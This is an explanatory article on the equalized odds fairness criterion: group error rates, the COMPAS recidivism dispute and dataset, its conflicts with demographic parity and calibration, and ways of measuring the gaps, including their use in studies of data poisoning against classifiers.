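# Equalized odds: definition, measurement and use in studies of data poisoning

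## Counting a classifier's errors group by group

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "likely to repay" and "likely to default". A classifier meets the criterion when it makes each of its two kinds of mistake at the same rate in every group, for instance women and men. Auditors mainly use it to check programs that help decide on loans, jobs or bail. Since about 2020, some researchers have also used it to study data poisoning. They corrupt the data a classifier learns from, then record how far the groups' error rates move apart. Both uses start by counting each kind of mistake in each group.

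### Four outcomes and four rates

A binary classifier labels each person positive or negative. Developers train it by running a learning algorithm on records of past cases, called the training data. Each record holds some features of a person (age, income, number of earlier arrests) and a true label showing how the case turned out. The developers then try the classifier on test data, a separate set of records with true labels that were not used in training, because a classifier can do well on the cases it learned from and badly on new ones.

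A positive outcome can be good or bad. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives passing a test as one example and committing a new crime on parole as another.

Setting the classifier's label beside the true label gives four possible outcomes. A true positive is a positive person whom the classifier labels positive, and a false negative is a positive person whom it labels negative. A false positive is a negative person whom it labels positive, and a true negative is a negative person whom it labels negative. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix, and several rates follow from it:

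- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier labels positive: true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives. The rest of that share, 1 − TPR, is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier labels positive: false positives divided by false positives plus true negatives.
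- Precision is the share of people labelled positive who really are positive: true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.
- The base rate is the share of all the people in a group who are truly positive. It describes the group, and the classifier has no influence on it.

Accuracy, the most familiar figure, is the share of all people whom the classifier labels correctly.

### A test set of 1,000 people

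Suppose a test set holds 1,000 people in two sensitive groups. A sensitive group is a set of people who share a value of an attribute, such as sex or race, that someone wants to use to compare the classifier's results. Group A has 800 members, 400 of them positive and 400 negative. Group B has 200 members, 50 positive and 150 negative. The classifier labels 320 of A's positives and 80 of A's negatives as positive, along with 35 of B's positives and 15 of B's negatives.

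| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 320 | 35 | 355 |
| False negatives | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| False positives | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| True negatives | 320 | 135 | 455 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The TPR is 320/400 = 0.80 in group A and 35/50 = 0.70 in group B. The FPR is 80/400 = 0.20 in group A and 15/150 = 0.10 in group B. (Precision equals TPR here only because, in each group, the classifier happens to label as many people positive as there are true positives and false negatives together. In general the two differ.)

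Nobody could read these differences off the overall accuracy of 81%. Breaking accuracy down by group makes matters worse, since group B then appears to get the better service, 85% against 80%. If the positive label means "will repay a loan", a person in group B who would repay still has a 30% chance of refusal, against 20% for such a person in group A. The reason is the base rate. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of its results on positives and on negatives:

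accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR).

The accuracy for group B is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.85. Three quarters of the group are negatives, and the classifier gets 90% of those right, so its lower rate of 70% on the positives has little effect on the accuracy.

People with the same sensitive group and the same true label form a cell. The example has four cells, of 400, 400, 50 and 150 people, and each TPR or FPR is calculated from one cell. Changing a group's mix of positives and negatives therefore doesn't change either rate, as long as each cell still contains the same kinds of people in the same proportions. Accuracy and precision combine a group's two cells, so they change with the base rate.

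### The COMPAS dispute

Group error rates became a public issue in May 2016, when the American investigative news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial score from Northpointe (now Equivant) that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in many parts of the United States consult it when deciding bail or sentences.

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth to see who was arrested again within two years. The score runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe describes 1 to 4 as low risk. The reporters counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend,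 which makes a new arrest the positive outcome. They then set out to drop everyone with less than two years of follow-up. The resulting two-year file held 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.51 (1,901 of 3,696) | 0.39 (966 of 2,454) |
| TPR | 0.72 (1,369 of 1,901) | 0.52 (505 of 966) |
| FPR | 0.45 (805 of 1,795) | 0.23 (349 of 1,488) |
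| Precision | 0.63 (1,369 of 2,174) | 0.59 (505 of 854) |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The score was about equally accurate for black and white defendants, but the kinds of error differed greatly. Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. These rates depend on the cut-off as well as the score. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as positive, the ratio of black to white defendants' false positive rates rose to about three.

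Northpointe answered that the score was unbiased because it predicted equally well for both groups, citing what amounts to precision. It said the figures on mistaken predictions were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". ProPublica replied that it stood by its findings, and quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a score might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence and biased from that of the defendant. In October, the academics Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) wrote in the *Washington Post*, in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, that the charge of bias was less clear than it had seemed.

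ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on most of the counts but divided them by different totals. ProPublica calculated the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk score, while Northpointe calculated the share of people with a higher-risk score who had a new arrest. The two measures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in one passage of its reply, where it described 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants as the shares of *higher-risk* defendants whom the score misclassified. On the published counts, those shares are 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants, which reverses the order of the groups. More data would not have settled the disagreement, which was over which measure should be used to judge whether a score is fair.

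### The COMPAS dataset

ProPublica published its COMPAS data, and researchers soon adopted the dataset as a standard test for new methods. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 81 used COMPAS. Only Adult, a set of American census records for predicting income, was used in more, with 118. German Credit, a set of bank loans from the 1970s, came third with 35.

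In most poisoning experiments that use the dataset, researchers train a new classifier on the defendants' records to predict a new arrest within two years, instead of using Northpointe's score. They then compare the classifier's error rates by race or sex. In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020), for example, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues gave their classifiers eight features, including age band, number of earlier offences and degree of the current charge. They trained on 80% of the records, tested on the other 20%, and used gender as the sensitive attribute.

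A common version of the data contains 6,172 people. The online tutorial *Measuring Group Fairness* breaks them down by the sheriff's racial categories: 3,175 African-American, 2,103 Caucasian, 509 Hispanic, 343 "other", 31 Asian and 11 Native American. Comparisons by race usually keep only the two largest groups.

The weakest part of the dataset is the true label, on which every TPR and FPR depends. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, stress that the dataset records re-arrest, while researchers want to measure re-offending, which nobody observes directly. Policing differs from place to place, so the gap between re-arrest and re-offending probably differs by race as well. Some of the "false positives" in the table above may be people who committed another crime but were not arrested. The dataset also contains clerical errors. ProPublica's reporters checked a random sample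 of 400 cases and found that 3.75% matched a score to the wrong criminal record.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by COMPAS screening date and found a further fault in the two-year file. People screened after 1 April 2014, too late for two full years of follow-up, were included only if they had a new arrest. This added 998 surplus reoffenders. Removing them lowers the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and also lowers precision. The FPR does not change, because everyone removed had a new arrest, and the false negative rate and accuracy hardly change. The fault therefore affects studies that compare error rates much less than studies that report precision.

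Bao and colleagues conclude that such data make a poor benchmark for claims about criminal justice. A poisoning experiment requires less of the data because it compares a classifier trained on clean data with one trained on corrupted data, using the same test labels. A large difference between the two is informative even when the labels are imperfect, but the size of either classifier's gap is weak evidence about justice in Broward County.

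### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change the resulting model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, class it as an attack on the training stage rather than on a finished model in use. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, think that an attacker often could not realistically invent loan applications from nothing. They find it more plausible that an insider could choose which past cases enter the training data, or make some of the decisions that later serve as true labels. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair, or to profit from skewed credit decisions.

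The usual measure of an attack's size is the poisoning ratio, ε, which is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean training records. Chang and colleagues and Mehrabi and colleagues both define it this way, and Chan and Tong (2025) use the same ratio in *Adversarial Bias*. The ratio is slightly larger than the poisoned share of the full training set. With 1,000 clean records and ε = 0.1, the attacker adds 100 records, which make up 100/1,100, or about 9%, of the training set.

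Chan and Tong designed their attack to preserve overall performance, so that it would go unnoticed if nobody monitored fairness towards the targeted group. The 1,000-person example shows why this is feasible. Suppose the example is a clean test set, meaning labelled data that the attacker has not touched, and poisoning makes the classifier miss 15 more of group B's 50 positives. Group B's TPR drops from 0.70 to 0.40, but overall accuracy falls only from 81.0% to 79.5%, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. If the poisoning also makes the classifier label 15 more of group A's negatives correctly, overall accuracy stays at 81.0%.

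## What equalized odds requires and what it permits

In the 1,000-person example, the classifier has a TPR of 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and an FPR of 0.20 in group A and 0.10 in group B. Equalized odds requires each rate to be the same in both groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named the criterion and gave it a general definition, which reduces to two equations when every label is either positive or negative.

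### The definition

A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its prediction Ŷ is independent of the sensitive group G given the true label Y. Someone who already knows a person's true label learns nothing more about the prediction from that person's group.

Independence given Y means that, among people with the same true label y, the chance of a positive prediction is the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

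When y = 1, each side of the equation is a group's TPR, and when y = 0, it is a group's FPR, so equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups. Negative predictions add no further condition, because the shares of positive and negative predictions in each cell add up to 1. Equal TPRs therefore also mean equal false negative rates. With more than two groups, all must have the same TPR and the same FPR.

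A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, because its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group. So does a useless one that labels everybody positive, or one that labels each person by coin toss. Groups with equal overall rates can also differ within subgroups. In an earlier version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), a paper on the COMPAS dispute, Alexandra Chouldechova noted that two groups with the same overall FPR may still have different FPRs among, for example, defendants with few earlier offences.

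Nor do the groups have to receive positive predictions equally often. The share of a group that the classifier labels positive is

base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR).

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

gap in positive predictions = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

McNamara (2019) proved this result in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*. The paper also showed that if a classifier is better than chance but imperfect, its predictions differ less between the groups than the true labels do, because TPR − FPR lies between 0 and 1. If both groups in the example had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20, the classifier would label 50% of group A and 35% of group B positive, a gap of 15 percentage points, compared with 25 points in the base rates.

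Equalized odds does not guarantee equal accuracy either, although Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) present equal accuracy as a general consequence in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*. If both groups in the example had a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, accuracy would be 80% for group A and 75% for group B. Accuracy must match only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals 1 − FPR.

### Other names, scores and equal opportunity

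Several groups of researchers arrived at equalized odds at about the same time, and it still has several names. Chouldechova (2017) calls it error rate balance in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Other writers call it separation, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists as an alternative name.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "disparate mistreatment" in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* for a difference between groups in any misclassification rate. The rates they list include the FPR, the false negative rate, the overall error rate, and the shares of wrong labels among people labeled positive and among people labeled negative. Avoiding disparate mistreatment is the same as satisfying equalized odds only when the rates being compared are the FPR and the false negative rate.

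Related criteria compare other quantities:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds (separation, error rate balance) | TPR and FPR |
| Equal opportunity | TPR |
| Predictive equality | FPR |
| Demographic parity (statistical parity) | Share of people labelled positive |
| Predictive parity | Precision |
| Calibration within groups | Share of truly positive people at each score, which must match the score |

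Many classifiers first give each person a score and then label everyone above a threshold positive. The definition extends to the score, which must be independent of the group given the true label. If it is, every threshold produces a classifier that satisfies equalized odds. But *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) points out that a classifier can have equal rates at one threshold and lose them when the threshold moves. A report that a classifier satisfies equalized odds therefore applies only to the threshold used in the measurement.

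Each group's ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold on a score varies. The score satisfies equalized odds if the groups' curves coincide at every threshold. If they don't, developers can still equalize the rates by giving each group its own threshold, sometimes with randomized decisions for people near it.

Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs. They intended it for cases where the positive label is the desirable one, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but the criterion does not constrain how often people who would default receive one. Some later papers, including McNamara's, use "equal opportunity" to mean equal FPRs. Their example is crime prediction, where the people with the desirable outcome are the negatives.

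Equal opportunity ignores false positives, so it can hold even when false positive rates differ greatly between groups. Makhlouf and colleagues construct a hiring example with 3 women and 97 men. Two of the women and two of the men are qualified, and the classifier selects one qualified person of each sex, so the TPR is 50% for both. It also selects 94 unqualified men and no unqualified women. Whether that is unfair depends on what a false positive does to people. An unqualified man who gets a job offer is not harmed, but if the classifier were choosing whom to dismiss, a false positive would be a good employee who lost a job. Zafar and colleagues similarly distinguish a court, which may care most about equal FPRs so that innocent people in one group do not go to jail more often, from a lender, which may care most about equal false negative rates.

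### The contrast with demographic parity

Demographic parity requires the classifier to label the same share of each group positive, regardless of the true labels. It is often applied alongside equalized odds, as in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), but the two can require opposite corrections.

A perfect classifier in the example would label 400 people in group A positive (50%) and 50 people in group B (25%), which violates demographic parity. Satisfying it would require at least 50 mistakes, for instance labelling 50 of group B's negatives positive. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity, since they see nothing discriminatory in a prediction that always matches the actual outcome. Following earlier work, they add that demographic parity permits a lender to choose borrowers carefully in one group and almost at random in another,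 as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. This can happen without bad intent if the lender has little data on the second group.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that a classifier can satisfy both criteria only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are random. The same result follows from McNamara's equation, in which the gap in positive predictions is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates. This product is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, and a classifier whose TPR equals its FPR does no better than chance.

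Demographic parity has the practical advantage that it can be checked without the true labels. It also works against existing differences between groups. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an employer with 20 male applicants, of whom 16 are qualified, and 20 female applicants, of whom 2 are. If the employer makes offers to eight qualified men and one qualified woman, the TPR is 50% and the FPR is zero for both sexes, so equalized odds holds. Over time, such decisions may help preserve the difference in qualifications. Demographic parity would require equal numbers of offers to men and women, so an employer who made more than four offers in total would have to make some to unqualified women. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial whether the long-term effect is a fault in equalized odds. A classifier can satisfy equalized odds while reproducing an existing inequality, and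 whether that inequality should exist is a question for social policy.

### What the criteria would cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues estimated the loss from imposing each criterion using FICO credit scores, which American lenders use to predict whether borrowers will repay. They used a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003 for Asian, black, Hispanic and white people, on a scale from 300 to 850. Anyone who fell 90 days or more behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months counted as a defaulter. The positive label was "did not default".

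They imagined a lender who makes money on applicants with a default risk below 18%, the rate that corresponds to the common cut-off score of 620. At exactly 18% the lender breaks even, so a loan to a defaulter must cost 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. They then calculated the most profitable way to lend under each of five rules.

| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit |
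|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its own most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race blind | Use one threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Accept the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Accept the same share of non-defaulters and the same share of defaulters in each group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Accept the same share of all people in each group | 69.8% |

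Under the race-blind and maximum-profit rules, black people who would have repaid had a much harder time getting a loan than others who would have repaid. Under demographic parity, the others had the harder time. Profit under equal opportunity was 7.2% below the maximum, less than a quarter of the loss under demographic parity.

Equalized odds cost far more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default more accurately for white people than for the other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender could use that accuracy to refuse a larger share of white defaulters than of other defaulters. Equalized odds required defaulters in every group to have the same chance of a loan, so the lender had to treat everyone as if the scores were only as accurate as they were for the group they predicted worst. The lender also became more cautious, which made it slightly harder for non-defaulters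 in every group to borrow.

The order of the rules is more informative than the percentages, because the lender was hypothetical and the profits would change with a different break-even rate. Hardt and colleagues also used default on any account rather than default on an individual new loan, which had a risk of only about 2%. They chose the measure with the higher rate because it showed the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly.

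### The conflict with precision and calibration

When base rates differ, groups with equal error rates generally have unequal precision. Suppose again that both groups have a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20. In group A, the classifier labels 320 positives and 80 negatives as positive, so a positive prediction is right 80% of the time. In group B, it labels 40 of the 50 positives and 30 of the 150 negatives as positive, so a positive prediction is right only 57% of the time. Only a quarter of group B is truly positive, compared with half of group A, so false positives make up a larger share of group B's positive predictions.

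Chouldechova expressed this as an identity. In a group of N people with base rate p, there are N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. Precision is the true positives' share of the two combined, so the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − precision) / precision. Setting the two versions of that ratio equal and solving for the FPR gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

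If two groups have the same precision and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ, because the FPR also depends on the base rate. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that the exceptions are equal base rates and a classifier that makes no false positives.

The identity explains much of the COMPAS dispute. In ProPublica's data, p / (1 − p) is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even with the same precision and TPR for both groups, the score's FPR would have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe defended the score on its precision and ProPublica criticised it for its error rates, but with these base rates, no score that produced false positives could have had equal precision and equal error rates across the two groups.

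Chouldechova set out three ways to respond. Developers can keep precision equal and equalize only the FPR, keep precision equal and equalize only the false negative rate, or let precision differ and equalize both error rates. With precision held at the white defendants' level of 59%, lowering the black defendants' FPR to match would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. Chouldechova thought letting precision differ might be best in at least some cases, and found that even small differences in precision left much more room to bring the error rates together.

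Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30% are truly positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
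- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are a version of equalized odds for average scores. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that these conditions and calibration within groups can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

McNamara's equation leads to the same result. Let m₁ be the average score of truly positive people and m₀ that of truly negative people. If both balance conditions hold, the gap between the groups' average scores is (m₁ − m₀) times the gap in their base rates. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so the gap in average scores must also equal the gap in base rates. Therefore, either the base rates are equal or m₁ − m₀ = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the second case requires every positive person to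 score 1 and every negative person to score 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the conflict remains even if the three conditions only have to hold approximately. The data must then come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction, and must come closer as the approximation gets tighter. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign without a computer.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that the theorems mainly reveal a clash between flawed definitions of fairness rather than a deeper limit on fair prediction. They think decision-makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone.

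### Biased labels

The arrest records in the COMPAS data measure offending imperfectly, and probably less accurately for one race than for another. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

A classifier can satisfy equalized odds by reproducing errors in the labels. Suppose that group A contains 400 offenders, all of whom the police arrest, and that group B contains 75, of whom the police arrest 50. A classifier that predicted the arrests perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups. Its TPR measured against actual offences would be 1 in group A and 0.67 in group B.

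Hardt and colleagues reply that users of the criterion must choose a reliable label, just as anyone who trains a classifier must. Zafar and colleagues consider demographic parity more suitable where the only labels are past human decisions that may be biased, as in recruitment and lending. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention another common remedy, predicting arrests for violent offences, because researchers believe uneven policing affects these arrests less than arrests for minor offences. All these replies accept the objection and shift the problem to choosing a label. But the objection is no reason to prefer precision or calibration, since both depend on the same labels.

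### Different causes, identical statistics

Equalized odds depends only on the joint statistics of the prediction, the true label and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and prove that none can distinguish between two situations that many people would judge differently.

In one situation, the groups repay loans at different rates, and the lender knows a feature of each applicant, such as financial activity, that is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score combines this feature with the applicant's group, or with a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home, which looks like profiling. In the other situation, the groups have different incomes, and an applicant's chance of repaying depends on income alone. The most accurate score is income, and using it does not seem directly discriminatory.

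To show that the statistics can be identical, Hardt and colleagues coded both the group g and the true label as +1 or −1, with each value applying to half of the population. In the profiling case, the feature is the true label plus random noise from a standard bell curve, and the best score is the feature plus g. In the income case, they drew incomes from a mixture of two bell curves, centred on g + 1 and g − 1 and weighted so that each group's incomes had the same distribution as its profiling scores. Repayment then depended on income in the same way that it was related to the profiling score. The two scores therefore have the same joint distribution with label and group, so they violate equalized odds to the same extent.

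The correction in both cases is also the same, which is to subtract g from the score. In the profiling case, this removes the direct use of group membership. In the income case, it gives applicants from the poorer group a higher score than equally well-off applicants from the richer one. Even with access to the features, telling the two cases apart would require assumptions about what causes what.

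Hardt and colleagues conclude that a violation of equalized odds is a reason to investigate but does not prove unfairness, and that satisfying the criterion does not prove fairness. They also point out that this kind of test may be the only one available to outsiders, who often have no access to a company's features or formula. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) contrasts criteria based on statistical association, including equalized odds, with causal definitions of fairness. Causal definitions can separate the two cases, but only for someone who already has good grounds for a particular account of the causes.

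### Equality by making one group worse off

A developer could give both groups in the example a TPR of 0.70 by making the classifier miss 40 more of group A's positives. This would close the gap without helping anyone in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023).

They illustrate it with an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer that misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. Developers could first relabel some uncertain black patients as high risk, which would catch more cancers but also lead to unnecessary scans. At some point, further changes would reduce accuracy too much. The developers could still close the remaining gap by relabelling some white patients as low risk, which would leave more cancers undetected among white patients.

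Levelling down also happens in ordinary use. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn on the Adult data and IBM's AI Fairness 360 on German Credit. In both, the rates converged partly because the worse-off group improved and partly because the better-off group declined, a decline that reporting only the gap would not show. This happens because the usual goal is to close the gap while keeping accuracy high. Changing the predictions about which the classifier is least certain reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain some of these.

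Mittelstadt and colleagues consider measures of equality useful for detecting that a system treats groups differently, but object to using them as the target when choosing a system. They propose minimum rates instead, such as a TPR of at least 0.80 in every group, which developers can meet by improving results for any group below the minimum.

Hardt and colleagues also defend equalized odds on the grounds that it gives lenders a reason to collect better data on the worst-predicted group. That group limits what a lender can achieve under equalized odds, so poor predictions for it lose the lender money. Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that a higher FPR is a sign of poor data. They predicted violent re-arrest from the Broward County data and scored how well the predictions ranked people by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants,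 although the FPR was much higher for black defendants. They could equalize the FPRs by discarding information about black defendants until the score for that group fell to 0.57. This example counts more against a rule that equalizes only FPRs than against equalized odds, because discarding information also lowers the TPR and would probably create a TPR gap between the groups.

### How risk is spread within a group

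Error rates can differ between groups even if every risk estimate is correct and everyone faces the same threshold. Take two groups of 200 people, C and D. In group C, 100 people have a 20% risk of reoffending and 100 have a 60% risk. In group D, 100 have a 10% risk and 100 have a 70% risk, so the base rate is 40% in both groups. A court that detains everyone with a risk above 50% will detain 100 people from each group. Among those who would not reoffend, it can expect to detain 40 of 120 in group C (33%) and 30 of 120 in group D (25%).

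| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Detained people who would reoffend | 60 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 40 of 120 | 30 of 120 |
| TPR | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| FPR | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Corbett-Davies and Goel base their main objection on this effect, which economists call infra-marginality. Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people close to the threshold, but error rates also count people far from it. In Broward County, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence, so the distribution of risk was bound to differ between the groups. A single detention threshold of 25% risk gave unequal FPRs. The optimal thresholds that equalized them were 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (One sentence of the paper swaps these two figures, but the discussion that follows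 only makes sense this way round.) Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both communities could lose, because the court would detain some white defendants of fairly low risk and release some black defendants of higher risk, whose victims would mostly be black.

The FPR can improve when a group's situation gets worse. Suppose the police began arresting black residents of Broward County for minor drug offences, and 500 of those arrested received low scores and had no later arrest. False positives would stay at 805, but the number of people with no new arrest would rise from 1,795 to 2,295, so the FPR would fall from 45% to 35%.

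One reply is that the problem shrinks as predictions improve, since a perfect classifier makes no errors in any group. In simulations, *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) found that the degree of infra-marginality stayed close to the classifier's error rate. This does little to solve the problem where accurate prediction is impossible, as it usually is with crime.

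Chouldechova's work suggests a stronger reply, that unequal error rates matter because of their effects on people. If a high-risk score brings a longer sentence, then among defendants who do not reoffend, the average sentences of black and white defendants differ by the extra time multiplied by the FPR gap. If the extra time were a year, then at the COMPAS rates black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants with no new arrest. Differences in recorded history do not explain the whole gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the degree of the charge.

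This reply assumes that the same decision does equal good or harm in every group, an assumption that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* makes explicit. Equalized odds matches a standard of equal benefit if people with the same true label have equal claims, if the decision makes a difference to them, and if each combination of decision and true label is worth the same in every group.

An unequal error rate can therefore burden a group without being evidence that anyone applied a different standard to it. This objection is weaker in poisoning experiments, because the clean and poisoned classifiers are evaluated on the same test set, so the distribution of risk alone cannot explain a change in the gap in error rates.

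## Turning two gaps into one number

Equalized odds is a yes-or-no condition, and on real data two groups' rates almost never match exactly. A classifier with a TPR gap of 0.01 therefore fails just as one with a gap of 0.50 does. Ranking classifiers, setting a tolerance or recording the effect of an attack requires a number. In *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), for example, one neural network learns to edit others so that they meet a requirement, and its training needs a quantity to reduce.

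The definition of equalized odds doesn't specify how to combine a gap in TPR with a gap in FPR, whether to subtract the rates or divide them, or what to do when there are more than two groups. Researchers and software developers have made these choices differently, sometimes using the same name for different measures.

### Four versions of the measure

Take each gap as group A's rate minus group B's. Four measures are in common use:

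- The equalized odds difference is the larger of the two gaps, ignoring their signs: max(|TPR gap|, |FPR gap|). It runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0.10 means that one rate differs by 0.10 and the other by no more than that.
- The mean of the absolute gaps is ½(|TPR gap| + |FPR gap|), which also runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0.10 can mean two gaps of 0.10, or one gap of 0.20 and one of zero.
- The average odds difference is ½(TPR gap + FPR gap). It keeps the signs and runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that, among people with the same true label, the classifier leans towards labelling members of group A positive.
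- The equalized odds ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, separately for TPR and FPR, and takes the smaller result. It runs from 0 to 1, and here 1 means parity.

The table applies them to several classifiers, starting with the 1,000-person example.

| Classifier | TPR gap | FPR gap | Larger absolute gap | Mean absolute gap | Signed average | Smaller ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
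| Original example | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
| Same, with group B's FPR at 0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| TPR 0.80 in both groups, FPR 0.20 in A and 0.40 in B | 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| COMPAS score, black minus white defendants | +0.20 | +0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | +0.21 | 0.52 |
| Everyone in A positive, everyone in B negative | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
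| Right about everyone in A, wrong about everyone in B | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier in the fifth row labels everyone in group A positive and everyone in group B negative. Its TPR and FPR are therefore both 1 in group A and both 0 in group B, so all three differences reach their maximum of 1. It would still label 55% of the people in the example correctly. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, point out that a model can easily behave like this if its inputs include the sensitive attribute. Large gaps are harder to produce without the attribute, so a small difference may reflect the choice of inputs more than any effort to be fair.

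### When opposite gaps cancel

The main weakness of the average odds difference is that gaps of opposite sign cancel, as the second row of the table shows. Suppose the classifier labels 45 of group B's 150 negatives positive instead of 15, which raises the group's FPR from 0.10 to 0.30. The TPR gap is still 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10, but the FPR gap is now 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. Their signed average is 0, although the groups differ in both rates.

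If the positive label means "will repay a loan", members of group B who would repay are still refused more often than their counterparts in group A, and members who would default now get loans more often. Overall accuracy has fallen from 81% to 78%, with all 30 new mistakes in group B. Yet the signed average has moved from +0.10 to 0, which looks like an improvement. The equalized odds difference stays at 0.10 because it doesn't account for the direction of the gaps. Of these gap measures, only the two signed gaps, reported separately, reveal the change.

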